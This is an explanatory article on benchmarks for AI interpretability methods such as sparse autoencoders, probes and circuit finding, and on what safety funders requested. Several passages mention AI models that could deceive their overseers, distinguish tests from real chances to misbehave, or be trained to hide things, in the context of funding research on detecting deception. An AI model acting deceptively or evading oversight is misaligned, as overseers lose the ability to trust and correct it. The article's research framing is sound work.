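# Standardized benchmarks for AI interpretability: why safety funders asked for them and what they measure

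## How interpretability methods work and why they are hard to grade

Interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network computes by examining its internals rather than only its answers. Developers write a language model's training procedure, but not the rules the model ends up following. Training adjusts billions of numbers until the model predicts text well, and researchers then have to find out what those numbers do together. Much of this work has a safety motive, because a model could behave well in every test and badly elsewhere. A black-box method, which uses only the model's inputs and outputs, could easily miss the difference.

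Researchers have invented interpretability methods faster than they have agreed on ways to compare them. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field by Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), describes the lack of standardised evaluation as a persistent challenge. Machine learning researchers usually address this problem with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a fixed way of scoring them. In 2025 the grantmaker Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving) asked for benchmarks for interpretability. A good score on one might mean that a method helps to make AI safer, or only that it does well on whatever the benchmark's designers found a way to measure. To judge which, one needs to know roughly what the methods do.

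### Activations, features and superposition

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers. At each point in the stack, it holds a list of numbers for each token, called an activation. Each layer reads the list that runs from layer to layer, which researchers call the residual stream, and adds its output to it. In Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google that many of the experiments use, this list has 2,304 entries. Just as a list of two numbers is a point on a sheet of paper, a list of 2,304 numbers is a point in a space with 2,304 dimensions, where "direction" has much the same meaning as usual.

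A feature is a property of the input or the computation that the network represents in its activations, such as the text being in French or a bracket still being open. Researchers define the term differently. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) considered three definitions: any function of the input, any property a human would understand, and any property to which a large enough network would reliably devote a neuron. They worked with the third but warned against settling on a definition too early. Under Barez and colleagues' stricter definition, a feature must predict the presence of a concept, and changing the feature must also change the model's behaviour.

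In the simplest arrangement, each feature would have its own neuron. A neuron here is a single entry in a list of numbers inside a layer, at a place where the network applies a nonlinear function to each entry separately. Elhage and colleagues point out that some image classifiers have neurons that detect curves, but neurons that each represent one feature seem to be rare in large language models. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on the theory of deep learning, gives the example of a neuron that might respond to city names, date formats, bits of programming languages and proper names. Researchers call a neuron like that polysemantic.

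The usual explanation is superposition, meaning that the network represents more features than it has dimensions, so features have to share dimensions. Elhage and colleagues demonstrated this in a tiny network that had to compress five features of varying importance into two numbers and then reconstruct all five. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept only the two most important ones, at right angles. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs. When each was absent 90% of the time, it stored all five, pointing to the corners of a pentagon.

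Because the directions in a pentagon are not at right angles, the features interfere with each other. When one is active, some of the others look slightly active too. If features are rare, they are seldom active at the same time, and a nonlinear function can filter out the small false readings. Larger spaces can hold many more features with little interference. A space with n dimensions has room for only n directions at exact right angles, but the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with n.

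This account of large language models is still a hypothesis. Barez and colleagues note that polysemantic neurons can arise even in a network with room for every feature, so finding them does not establish superposition. Neurons may also be a better unit of analysis than this account suggests. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that the neurons inside a model's layers give as sparse a description of its workings as the learned dictionaries built to replace them.

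### The sparse autoencoder

Those dictionaries come from sparse autoencoders (SAEs). An SAE is a small separate network that researchers train to rewrite an activation as a sum of a few directions from a large dictionary. If superposition is roughly right, an activation is a sum of a few feature directions out of a very large set, and the SAE is meant to find that set. Each dictionary entry is a latent, which is active or inactive on a given input. Many papers also call latents "features", which is unfortunate because it is an open question whether a given latent matches any feature of the model.

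Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, give the standard design, which amounts to three lines:

```
encoder:  h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)
decoder:  x̂ = W_D h + b_D
loss:     ‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁
```

Here x is the activation. For each latent, the encoder takes a weighted sum of the entries of x and adds a constant. The ReLU function then replaces every negative result with zero, which leaves most latents inactive. The decoder multiplies each latent's value by that latent's direction, then adds up the results and another constant to give x̂, the reconstruction. Training adjusts all the weights to make the loss small over many activations. The loss is the squared distance between the activation and its reconstruction, plus the sum of the latents' values multiplied by λ, a number the researcher chooses.

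Researchers want a low L0, the average number of latents active at once. They penalise the sum of the latents' values instead because training needs a measure that responds to small changes, and lowering a latent from 0.5 to 0.4 leaves the count the same. An SAE could cut this penalty to a tenth without becoming sparser by making every value ten times smaller and every direction ten times longer, so researchers fix the directions at length one. The penalty also lowers the values of latents that should be strongly active, which several later designs try to avoid. TopK SAEs drop the penalty and keep only the k largest latents for each input, BatchTopK SAEs apply the same limit across a batch of inputs, and JumpReLU SAEs learn a separate threshold for each latent.

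The numbers and the latents' meanings in this example are invented. Suppose the activation is x = (−1, 2) and the dictionary has three latents. The encoder multiplies x by each latent's direction and subtracts 0.2, and the decoder adds no constant.

| Latent | Direction | Before ReLU | After ReLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: French text | (1, 0) | −1.2 | 0 |
| 2: place name | (−0.6, 0.8) | 2.0 | 2.0 |
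| 3: computer code | (−0.6, −0.8) | −1.2 | 0 |

Only latent 2 is active. The reconstruction is 2.0 × (−0.6, 0.8) = (−1.2, 1.6). It misses the activation by 0.2 in one entry and 0.4 in the other, so the squared error is 0.04 + 0.16 = 0.20. With λ = 0.3, the penalty is 0.3 × 2.0 = 0.60, and the loss is 0.20 + 0.60 = 0.80.

A different encoder could have set latent 1 to 0.5 and latent 2 to 2.5, which would reproduce the activation with zero error. The loss would then be just the penalty, 0.3 × 3.0 = 0.90. The sparser answer has a lower loss, so training would favor it. If λ were 0.1 instead, the loss would be 0.40 for the sparse answer and 0.30 for the exact one, so training would favor the exact one. The two answers are different accounts of what the network represents (a place name, or a place name in a French text), and the researcher's choice of λ determines which one training favors.

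Real SAEs do the same thing at a larger scale. In *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026) trained SAEs on Gemma-2-2B with 500 million tokens of text. Each SAE had 73,728 latents, 32 times the length of the activation. L0 is usually between 20 and 200, a range where earlier work found the most interpretable latents. Training does not label the latents, so to name one, researchers collect the passages on which it is most active, and then they or a language model look for what the passages have in common.

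### Probes, steering, patching and circuits

Unlike an SAE, a probe needs labels. It is a simple classifier that researchers train on activations to detect a property they have chosen in advance. For example, a probe trained on activations from a thousand film reviews, each labelled favourable or unfavourable, can learn a direction that separates the two. High accuracy shows that the information is present in the activation, but not that the model uses it. The information may be left over from an earlier step, or the probe may have detected something that merely correlates with the property.

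Steering means changing a model's behaviour by altering its activations as it runs. For example, adding a certain direction to the residual stream can make a chat model refuse requests, and subtracting it can make the model comply. This provides causal evidence, which a probe's accuracy cannot, though Barez and colleagues caution that a direction that works may not be the only way the model represents refusal.

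Activation patching replaces an internal value with the one from another input, so that researchers can watch the output change. In an example from *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025), one runs the model on "the capital of Italy is", saves an activation, and inserts it at the same place during a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, that place in the network carries information about which country the question concerns. The method only picks up differences between the two inputs. Both answers are cities, so the swap reveals nothing about how the model settles on a city in the first place. (A close relative, the interchange intervention, checks whether an activation plays the part of a particular variable in an algorithm that researchers think the model follows.)

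With enough swaps of this kind, researchers can look for a circuit, the subset of a network's components and connections that carries out a given task. The textbook example is a circuit that continues a repeated sequence such as A B C A B. One attention head, a component that moves information between tokens, copies a trace of each token to the next position, so the position of C holds a trace of B. At the second B, a later head finds that trace, and the model predicts C. Researchers can test a proposed circuit by disabling it, which should make the model worse at the task, and by disabling everything else, which should leave the model still able to do it. In practice, circuits seldom pass both tests while staying small. Barez and colleagues say a circuit typically explains 60–80% of the variance in the behaviour.

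### What a test can measure

To tell which account of the activation in the invented example is correct, someone would have to know whether the network represents French text there. Nobody has that kind of knowledge about a real language model. There is no list of its true features to grade an SAE against, and much the same is true of its circuits. Researchers therefore use proxy metrics, which stand in for the quantity that matters because they are easier to measure. For SAEs, the usual proxy is reconstruction quality at a given L0.

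Karvonen and colleagues observe that an SAE with unlimited latents and an L0 of 1 could reconstruct everything perfectly. It would need a separate latent for every activation it met, which would make it a lookup table rather than an explanation. Reading the passages that activate a latent and finding that they make sense isn't enough evidence either. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* notes that people can often find a plausible story for an arbitrarily chosen direction too.

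A better-founded test checks a method's output against a known answer, or ground truth. Researchers can compile a short program into a network's weights, or generate artificial activations from features they chose, and then check whether the method recovers them. Korznikov and colleagues built artificial activations of 100 numbers each from 3,200 random directions, with about 20 active at a time. When every direction was equally common, a BatchTopK SAE explained about 67% of the variance in these activations, but its dictionary closely matched only 3 of the 3,200 true directions. A TopK SAE recovered nearly all of them. A method can therefore reconstruct activations fairly well while recovering almost none of the features that produced them. It is unclear how far such results apply to language models, because the artificial activations were built to fit the superposition hypothesis and a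 real model's activations may not fit it.

Researchers keep using proxy metrics because they can compute them on any model they have access to. Some of these metrics are more informative than a numerical comparison of the activation and its reconstruction. For example, researchers can replace the activation with the reconstruction and measure how much worse the model becomes at predicting text. When they did this to GPT-4 with an SAE of 16 million latents, its predictions fell to the level of a model with a tenth of its training compute. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* cites this result as a sign that reconstruction errors are still too high. The drop is meaningful, but it only measures how much the SAE loses, not whether the remaining latents correspond to anything.

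Researchers can also measure success at a practical task, such as detecting harmful requests or removing dangerous knowledge from a model. This comes closest to what someone worried about safety would want to know. But if a plain probe, or asking another language model, detects harmful requests better than an SAE does, the SAE's success is a weak argument for using it. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* therefore treats beating relevant alternatives on real tasks that weren't chosen to favor the method as the highest standard of evaluation. Even that standard does not establish whether an explanation is true. A detector can work by relying on words that tend to appear in harmful requests, and a correct account of a mechanism may not help with the task.

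Researchers have tended to choose among these tests according to the method they are evaluating. They score SAEs on reconstruction and sparsity, circuits on how much of a behaviour they recover, and steering directions on how far they shift the output. Barez and colleagues point out that researchers can use all three to steer a model, so the methods are in some sense competing tools, but researchers can't tell from the usual scores which steers best.

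## What funders asked for and what they paid for

Open Philanthropy asked for interpretability benchmarks as part of its *Request for Proposals* (2025), a much larger call for AI safety research that opened early that year with a deadline of 15 April. It planned to spend about $40 million over five months, or substantially more if the applications were good enough. That money had to cover 21 research areas, seven of them under model transparency. Grants would typically be between $50,000 and $5 million.

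Open Philanthropy argued for studying model internals partly because it had doubts about behavioural testing. Many current safety techniques only work if the model can't outsmart the people overseeing it. A sufficiently capable model could deceive them, or tell a test from a real opportunity to misbehave. To trust such a model, people would need some way to predict how it will act in new settings, and Open Philanthropy thought that making its internal structure easier to understand might provide one. A benchmark could help researchers pick better methods, and those methods might eventually help someone predict what a model will do, but a benchmark score is direct evidence only about which method to choose.

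### The complaint about evidence

Open Philanthropy's guide for applicants, *TAIS RFP* (2025), short for "technical AI safety request for proposals," has a brief entry on interpretability benchmarks. The funder wrote there that progress in interpretability had been "plagued by a lack of consensus" about how to measure it and what standard of evidence a claim about a model's internals should meet.

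Agreeing on how to score a circuit is a separate problem from deciding what the score shows. Suppose two teams test a proposed circuit by disabling everything outside it, but one sets the disabled parts to zero and the other sets them to their average values. The teams get different scores for the same circuit. A shared benchmark can fix this by specifying one procedure, but it can't settle whether recovering 80% of the behaviour is enough to say that the circuit is the mechanism.

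Open Philanthropy supported the complaint with four papers, by Miller, Goldowsky-Dill, Chan and Geiger and their colleagues. Elsewhere in the guide, it concluded from Miller's and Goldowsky-Dill's papers that the best current techniques are not faithful enough to what happens inside the model, and that this probably prevents them from achieving many safety-relevant goals. *MIB* (Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) also cites Miller's paper for the point that researchers have largely not standardised their metrics for circuits, so people who develop the methods shared the funder's complaint, at least about circuits.

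Open Philanthropy proposed benchmarks for interpretability by analogy with AI capabilities research. By its account, similar debates about capabilities had led researchers to develop high-quality benchmarks, which gave the field a standard measure of progress and a clear target. It hoped for the same in interpretability.

The analogy seems weaker than the funder made it sound. Someone who writes a mathematics benchmark knows the answers to the problems, but someone who writes an interpretability benchmark usually has to rely on a proxy metric, which researchers may improve without improving anything else. In a separate 2025 call, Open Philanthropy also described existing benchmarks for risk-relevant capabilities as inadequate. When it asked for benchmarks of AI agents in 2023, in a call that led to $25 million in grants, one of its top priorities was "construct validity", meaning how closely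 a measurement reflects what it is supposed to measure. It could ask for agent tasks that come up in real professions, but it is much less obvious where the tasks for an interpretability benchmark should come from.

### What a benchmark could aim for

Open Philanthropy got around part of this difficulty by asking for less. It wanted benchmarks for "intermediate progress in understanding model internals", which is a more modest thing than a test of whether a method makes AI safer. An applicant could argue that interpretability research should aim for some particular intermediate goal and then turn that goal into a benchmark. The goal could come from theory or from a practical application. One goal of the theoretical sort is to separate related facts inside a model, so that researchers could make it place Paris in Japan while it still gives French as the language spoken there. (RAVEL, a test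 that both SAEBench and MIB use, scores methods on this.)

The value of a benchmark like that depends mostly on the argument for its goal. If separating facts about cities has little to do with, say, noticing that a model is lying, then measuring it very carefully won't help. Open Philanthropy listed no eligibility criteria for benchmark proposals, although it did for most other areas, and it did not require applicants to check whether higher-scoring methods were also more useful for some safety task. This is understandable in a field with few such tasks to check against, but it means a benchmark could meet the request without any evidence that its scores matter for safety.

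The funder also suggested collections of networks that carry out a known algorithm, where the challenge is to identify the algorithm. It based this suggestion on InterpBench, by Gupta and colleagues, but had two reservations about that benchmark.

Open Philanthropy asked for networks whose builders constrain them as little as possible and leave much of the structure "up to the model", because a benchmark could otherwise end up rewarding methods for sharing its designers' assumptions. InterpBench, for example, assumes that a separate component performs each part of the network's algorithm. Real networks probably aren't divided so neatly. If two computations share a component, a good method should be able to separate them, but InterpBench gives no credit for this.

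The funder's other reservation was that the algorithms should resemble those in real networks. It admitted that nobody knows what those are, and suggested training a network to carry out many algorithms at once as a step in the right direction. Both kinds of realism make the ground truth less certain, and the network is built to provide that ground truth. The more the network's arrangement is left to training, the less sure the builder can be that it follows the intended algorithm in the intended way.

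### Practical uses came first

Open Philanthropy starred its favourite areas and put a dagger on those where it would set a high bar. Of the 21 areas, eight had a star, three had a dagger, and ten, including interpretability benchmarks, had neither. Open Philanthropy encouraged applicants considering several areas to choose a starred one, so a researcher who could either build a benchmark or try out a method on a practical problem had a reason to choose the practical problem.

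The only star under model transparency went to applications of white-box techniques, which use a model's internals. Open Philanthropy observed that interpretability had seen few real-world applications and that researchers had found few cases where it beat black-box methods. Here it did set an eligibility criterion, requiring projects to compare the strongest white-box and black-box methods available for the task. It cited Durmus and colleagues, who had found that steering a model with SAE latents reduced bias no better than careful prompting. It also cited Wu and Hilton, who had found that a black-box sampling technique beat one that relied on activations at estimating the probability of very rare outputs.

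Open Philanthropy wanted these projects partly for their results and partly because it thought working on real problems was a good way to improve the methods. It also asked applicants to turn their performance metrics into reproducible benchmarks where they could. So in its favourite interpretability area, it wanted benchmarks scored on a practical task. Similarly, for new, more transparent model architectures, an area with a dagger, it suggested that applicants could look for behaviours that had become easier to explain, "or even better", measure success at a downstream application.

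Open Philanthropy knew of no case in which probes had proved useful for realistic oversight of AI systems, and it thought the field would also benefit from rigorous benchmarks of probe quality. When researchers have plenty of labelled examples, it wanted them to compare the probe with a copy of the model fine-tuned (trained further) on those labels to act as a classifier. When labels are scarce, it wanted them to compare the probe with a model simply prompted to do the job. It added that a probe that loses to these alternatives may still be worth having if combining the two works better than using the alternative alone. A leaderboard that ranks each method separately would not show this benefit.

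The funder wanted researchers to diversify beyond SAEs, then the most widely studied way of finding features. Other things being equal, it preferred substantially different techniques, and it warned against "hill-climbing", which means making small changes to an existing technique to raise an established score. But it also told applicants to compare new techniques with existing ones on whichever parts of SAEBench were suitable.

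Researchers can follow both instructions by using SAEBench to check ideas that came from elsewhere, but this may be hard in practice. If reviewers come to expect a SAEBench score, researchers will have a reason to work on methods that score well. SAEBench was also developed around dictionaries of sparse latents, so the more a new method departs from that design, the fewer of the tests will suit it.

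The same part of the guide addresses the complaint about standards of evidence more directly. A flexible enough probe can learn to compute a property from the activations even if the model doesn't represent that property. To rule this out, Open Philanthropy suggested retraining the probe on the same data with random labels, and on the real data with activations from a suitably randomised model. If the probe is about as accurate in these conditions as it was originally, its accuracy is poor evidence about what the model has learned. The funder also wanted researchers to test whether a proposed representation generalises to new data, and whether changing it steers the model's output as expected.

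### The grants behind the suites

Open Philanthropy is very unlikely to have paid for SAEBench or MIB through this call, because both came too early. The guide for applicants already mentioned SAEBench, and the SAEBench paper came out in March 2025. The MIB paper followed in April, the month of the application deadline, and Open Philanthropy expected to need roughly two months to reach a decision after receiving a full proposal.

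Open Philanthropy had, however, been funding the people who built the benchmarks. Karvonen and colleagues worked on SAEBench in the ML Alignment & Theory Scholars programme (MATS), which gives newer researchers talks, workshops and a mentor. They acknowledge an unspecified grant from Open Philanthropy and a grant of computing time from the company Lambda. The Open Philanthropy money most likely came from its general support for MATS. Its *AI Safety Support* page lists two grants for the programme in May 2024, totalling $2,381,609, and its *MATS Research* page lists two more in June, totalling $3,382,029. All four were for the programme's sixth and seventh rounds. Open Philanthropy classed them as "capacity building", so if the money came from these grants, SAEBench was a by-product of funding for training researchers.

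MIB (Mueller and colleagues) acknowledges Open Philanthropy grants to four of its authors (Atticus Geiger, Yonatan Belinkov, Nikhil Prakash and David Bau), as well as support from other funders. Open Philanthropy's relationship with Bau and Belinkov goes back several years. In April 2022, they were among the interpretability recipients in a $16.6 million round of grants for alignment research, according to Good Ventures' *Funding for AI Alignment Projects Working With Deep Learning Systems*. (Good Ventures is a foundation that pays for many of the grants Open Philanthropy recommends.) Technion's *Prestigious Grant Awarded to Prof. Yonatan Belinkov* (2023) announced a joint award to the two men for developing interpretable methods to control AI. Open Philanthropy's October 2021 call for interpretability research, *Interpretability* (Bergal and Beckstead, 2021), asked researchers to reverse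 engineer networks into understandable algorithms and did not ask for benchmarks.

Two more grants came in 2024. The first, dated May, was $1,095,017 over two years for Bau's research on interpreting language models, according to Longterm Wiki's *Grant* page for Northeastern University, which copies the funder's own record. Open Philanthropy also recommended $737,000 over two years for the Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group, which Geiger leads, to fund interpretability research, open-source course materials and a mentorship programme. Good Ventures' *Practical AI Alignment and Interpretability Research Group* page dates this award to September.

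None of these records mentions a benchmark. Some of the money probably helped pay for MIB, since the MIB paper says so, but there is no way to tell how much. The grants supported researchers and their broad programmes of work, and building a benchmark seems to have been the researchers' own idea. The suites are therefore better evidence of what people in the field thought it needed than of what Open Philanthropy wanted.

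The people who write the tests often develop the methods being tested. Geiger helped to invent distributed alignment search, one of the main methods that MIB evaluates. Neel Nanda supervised the work on SAEBench and co-authored the paper on the Matryoshka SAE, one of the seven SAE designs that SAEBench compares. This overlap is hard to avoid in a small field, and it isn't evidence that anyone biased the scoring. But researchers' ideas about what a good method should do tend to shape both the methods they invent and the tests they write, so the results would be more convincing if outsiders chose some of the tests.

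Open Philanthropy also helped fund an open competition to get other researchers to use MIB, alongside the Azrieli Foundation, Google and the European Union (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025, *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task*). Three teams entered the track on finding circuits, and one entered the track on finding causal variables (intermediate quantities that a model is supposed to compute). Four entries is a slow start for a common standard, which is only useful if people adopt it, but the organisers have kept the leaderboard open.

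A limited search found no public record of a grant for an interpretability benchmark from the 2025 call. The nearest candidate is a gift of $743,500 to Stanford University in April 2025 for interpretability research led by Christopher Potts, who co-wrote RAVEL. Longterm Wiki's *Grant* page for Stanford doesn't mention the call or benchmarks, so the timing may be a coincidence. It is therefore unclear how much, if any, of the planned $40 million went to the benchmarks that Open Philanthropy asked for.

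### A stricter request in 2026

A year later another philanthropy, Schmidt Sciences, opened a call for interpretability research with a deadline of 26 May 2026. It offered $300,000 to $1 million per project over one to three years, and described the programme as a pilot that could lead to a much larger investment if it found signs of meaningful progress. The programme focuses solely on whether interpretability methods can detect deceptive behaviour in language models and steer models away from it.

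Its criteria for success were that tools should work in realistic cases, "moving beyond typical academic benchmarks", and should outperform baselines that have no access to the model's weights (the numbers that training adjusts). The comparison was meant to prove that researchers can use their understanding of a model's internals.

However, a tool could pass that test without helping researchers understand much about the model. Schmidt Sciences regards supervised probes as the best current way to detect deceptive behaviour, but even if a probe beat every black-box method, researchers would not learn from it how the model comes to deceive people, or whether the probe would still work on the next model. This may not matter much to someone who just wants a good detector. It matters more for Open Philanthropy's long-term aim of predicting how a model will behave in untested situations.

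The call also lists topics that are out of scope, including research on SAE objectives, the quantities that SAEs learn to optimise, if it "does not evaluate effects on monitoring or steering efficacy". A researcher whose new SAE reconstructed activations more accurately at the same L0 would have to show that it was also better for monitoring or steering a model. MIB would probably not qualify either, because it sets downstream applications aside. Schmidt Sciences still invited new evaluations, as long as they could advance the understanding of deceptive behaviour, and it asked for evidence that steering methods work on text that models produce themselves in realistic settings.

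It was also interested in negative results, such as evidence that ordinary fine-tuning consistently outperforms steering methods inspired by interpretability. It is useful for a funder to say this, because researchers who expect to be paid only for successes have a reason to keep looking for a task on which their method performs best.

A narrower goal still leaves the problem of ground truth. Schmidt Sciences defines deceptive behaviour as a contradiction between what a model says or does and what it internally represents as true or as the best action. Scoring a detector by this definition requires knowing what the model represents, which is what the detector is meant to reveal. Researchers can partly address this by choosing questions that the model answers correctly in other circumstances, but this relies on an assumption about the model's internals. They can also train a model to hide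 something, though it may not deceive people in the way an ordinary model would.

The two calls are probably not enough to show that funders lost patience with benchmarks between 2025 and 2026, because they came from different organisations and Open Philanthropy had already demanded black-box comparisons in its starred area. The bigger difference is that Schmidt Sciences offered no separate route for intermediate progress.

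A funder could reasonably support a method that does not yet beat a well-written prompt, because the method might need years of work to do so and judging it only on current tasks could mean dropping it too early. But the same argument could be made for a method that will never be useful. Open Philanthropy did not say how long a method could keep improving its benchmark scores, without beating a simpler alternative at anything practical, before the lack of results should count against it.

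## Tests on networks whose workings are known

Researchers can check a method against ground truth by testing it on something whose workings they already know. *Tracr* (Lindner, Kramár and colleagues, 2023) compares working without such tests to inventing a microscope lens without ever pointing it at a familiar object. Since then, researchers have built such tests from compiled programs, specially trained networks, board games and artificial activations.

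### Compiling a program into a network

Tracr is a compiler from Google DeepMind. The user writes a short program in RASP, a language whose operations correspond to the parts of a transformer (the type of network behind most language models). Tracr then works out weights that make a transformer carry out the program, without any training. One example computes what fraction of the tokens so far are "x":

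```
is_x = (tokens == "x")
prevs = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

On the input x a c x, the first line gives 1, 0, 0, 1. The second line selects, for each position, that position and all earlier ones. The third averages the selected values, which gives 1, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2. Tracr turns the first line into a feed-forward layer, which processes each token's activation separately, and the other two into an attention head. The residual stream has 14 entries: twelve describe the input, one holds is_x and one holds the answer. Anyone testing a probe or circuit-finding method on this network therefore knows what each component does and where it stores its result.

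Real networks are much less tidy. Tracr gives every variable its own dimensions, so there is no superposition, and most of the weights are zero. To make their networks more realistic, Lindner and colleagues trained a compression of the residual stream. The fraction program worked as well with 6 entries in the stream as with 14. A sorting program also stayed almost perfectly accurate, but the outputs of its layers no longer matched the original's, so the program was no longer an exact account of how the network sorted. The cosine similarity between the two sets of outputs, which is 1 when two lists of numbers point in the same direction, was only about 0.8. The original network had a separate entry for each position a token could move to, whereas the compressed one seemed to store the position as a single number.

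Lindner and colleagues recommend treating tests on compiled networks as a minimum requirement. Researchers now use Tracr mostly to build other tests. Conmy and colleagues used it to check ACDC, an automatic circuit finder, and TracrBench adds many more programs for it, written by language models.

### Training a network to follow a circuit

Gupta, Arcuschin and colleagues (2024) built *InterpBench* to provide networks with known circuits but ordinary-looking weights. They used compiled Tracr networks as templates and assigned each component of a template to a component of a new network. They then trained the new network until swapping activations had the same effect in both.

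With the fraction program, for example, both networks receive x a c x, but the researchers replace the output of the component that computes is_x with its output on a x x a. The template now averages 0, 1, 1, 0 and outputs 0, 1/2, 2/3, 1/2. Training pushes the new network to produce the same output after the same swap. If it does so for thousands of input pairs, that is good evidence that the assigned component carries that variable.

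Geiger and colleagues invented this kind of training, but it lets components outside the intended circuit influence the answer. Gupta and colleagues added a penalty that applies whenever a swap outside the circuit changes the output. They trained their 16 main networks until the networks passed both kinds of swap test on all the held-out examples. Of the 86 networks in the full collection, 85 follow Tracr programs and one follows a simplified version of a circuit that researchers had found by hand in the language model GPT-2.

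Even in these networks, the ground truth is not perfect. Replacing a component outside the circuit with its average activation hardly ever changed the output, as intended. Setting it to zero sometimes did, and in one network zeroing a typical outside component changed the output on 75% of inputs. Gupta and colleagues accept that their circuits may not be entirely correct, but note that many researchers consider zeroing unreliable because it can put a network into states it never normally reaches.

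Each circuit-finding method ranks the network's connections. Its score is the probability that a randomly chosen connection from the true circuit ranks above a randomly chosen one from outside it, so guessing gets 0.5 and a perfect ranking gets 1. ACDC, which removes connections one at a time and keeps those that matter, clearly beat subnetwork probing, which learns a mask over the network's components. An earlier comparison, mostly on circuits found by hand, had rated the two about equal. Edge attribution patching estimates the effect of every connection at once from gradients, which measure how strongly the output responds to tiny changes. It did poorly, but a version that smooths the gradients was statistically indistinguishable from ACDC.

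Gupta and colleagues noticed that the gradients in their networks were very small, possibly because they had trained the networks to perfect scores. If the small gradients are why the simpler gradient method lost, its low score reflects how they made the networks more than how well it would do on an ordinary one.

MIB includes one of the InterpBench networks. *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?* (Khan, Kohli and colleagues, 2026) used 84 of the networks to test a later step, explaining a circuit once someone has found it. AI agents received the circuits and tools for experimenting on them, and had to assign each of 163 components to one of five roles. The best agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4.6, got 79% right, while always guessing the most common role would get 44%. The agents did worse at describing in words what each component does,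 with a best average score of 0.59 out of 1.

Built networks also reduce the risk that an agent will recall published findings about a circuit. Khan and colleagues left out the tasks based on the famous GPT-2 circuit for this reason. They also tried their agents on an addition circuit in Llama-3-8B, an ordinary language model. The Claude agent's explanations agreed with an earlier analysis by other researchers for 8 of 10 components, but that analysis could be wrong.

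### Board games with a known state

*Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability* (Karvonen, Wright and colleagues, 2024) takes its known answers from the games a network was trained on, without modifying the network. It uses two small transformers that learned to predict moves, one from 20 million Othello games and one from 16 million chess games. The training data listed only the moves, not the board. Yet the chess model predicts a legal move 99.8% of the time, and probes can read the position of the pieces from its activations. The moves determine the board, so researchers know at every point whether, say, a white knight is on f3. Chess has 768 facts of this kind (64 squares times 12 types of piece), and Othello has 128.

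Karvonen and colleagues tested whether the latents of an SAE correspond to these facts. They used F1, which combines precision (how often a detector is right when it fires) with recall (how many of the true cases it catches):

```
F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)
```

Their coverage score finds the single latent that best detects each fact and averages the F1 scores of these latents. Their board reconstruction score can use several latents for each fact. The researchers use 1,000 games to find the latents that detect a fact with at least 95% precision, then predict that fact in another 1,000 games whenever any of those latents is active.

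| Best result | Chess: coverage | Chess: reconstruction | Othello: coverage | Othello: reconstruction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAE on a network with random weights | 0.11 | 0.01 | 0.27 | 0.08 |
| SAE on the trained network | 0.48 | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.95 |
| Probes | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The low scores on random weights show that the SAEs captured something the networks had learned. The difference between coverage and reconstruction suggests that the latents together represented most of the board, but that individual latents seldom corresponded to individual facts about it. The probes were trained with labels, and their scores show that the activations contained information the SAEs missed. The new scores also distinguished between SAEs that were similar on the usual proxy metrics. For example, doubling the number of latents from 4,096 to 8,192 improved coverage and board reconstruction,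 while sparsity and the effect on the model's predictions stayed about the same.

Researchers can know the state of the board without knowing how the model represents it. These models mostly track "my" pieces and "the opponent's" pieces rather than white and black. Karvonen and colleagues knew this from earlier work, so they used only activations from just before white's move, when the two descriptions agree. Otherwise, an SAE could have scored lower for finding the concepts the model actually uses. Someone designing such a test for a less familiar model may not know which precautions to take. Karvonen and colleagues also acknowledge that their scores don't show whether the features are useful for downstream tasks.

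Researchers still study the Othello model. *From States to Dynamics* (2026), for example, is about detecting rule violations in it. But SAE evaluation now mostly uses other models. In 2025 a larger team, again led by Karvonen, released SAEBench, which uses ordinary language models and so has no known board to check results against.

### Artificial activations

Chanin and Garriga-Alonso (2026), in *SynthSAEBench*, do without a network altogether and generate the activations directly. Authors of SAE papers had often done this on a small scale, some with fewer than ten independent features, and their set-ups differed too much to compare. The standard version of SynthSAEBench has 16,384 features in 768 dimensions. Each feature is a direction of length one, and the directions start out random and then move apart to reduce their overlap. An activation is a weighted sum of them:

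```
a = c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + c₁₆₃₈₄d₁₆₃₈₄ + b
```

Here d₁ is the direction of the first feature, c₁ is its strength (zero unless the feature fires), and b is a constant. About 34 features fire at a time. The formula implements the superposition hypothesis, with three complications that the designers expect in real models.

The features' firing rates follow a power law, as word frequencies do, ranging from 40% for the most common feature to 0.05% for the rarest.

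The generator also makes some features tend to fire together. For each activation, it draws a number from a bell curve for every feature, and the feature fires if its number is above a threshold, which is higher for rarer features. The draws are correlated because they depend partly on shared random numbers.

Finally, 10,880 of the features form a hierarchy of 128 trees. Each tree has one feature at the top, then 4, 16 and 64 on the levels below. A feature can fire only if its parent does, and only one child of each parent can fire at a time. For instance, "golden retriever" would fire only with "dog" and never with "poodle". A child also fires more strongly when its parent fires more strongly.

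The SAE gets only the activations. Chanin and Garriga-Alonso recommend 4,096 latents, a quarter of the number of features, because they think SAEs for real language models also have fewer latents than there are features to find.

The first of the two main scores, MCC (mean correlation coefficient), measures whether the SAE has learned the right directions. It pairs each latent with a different feature, choosing the pairs that make the total cosine similarity as high as possible, and takes the average. (It ignores minus signs.) In this invented example, there are two features and two latents:

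| Cosine similarity | "Dog" (1, 0) | "Leash" (0, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Latent 1 (1, 0) | 1.0 | 0 |
| Latent 2 (0.8, 0.6) | 0.8 | 0.6 |

Pairing latent 1 with "dog" and latent 2 with "leash" gives 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6. The reverse pairing gives 0 + 0.8 = 0.8. The first total is higher, so the MCC is 1.6 / 2 = 0.8. Latent 2 mixes the two features, a common error when dogs and leashes often appear together.

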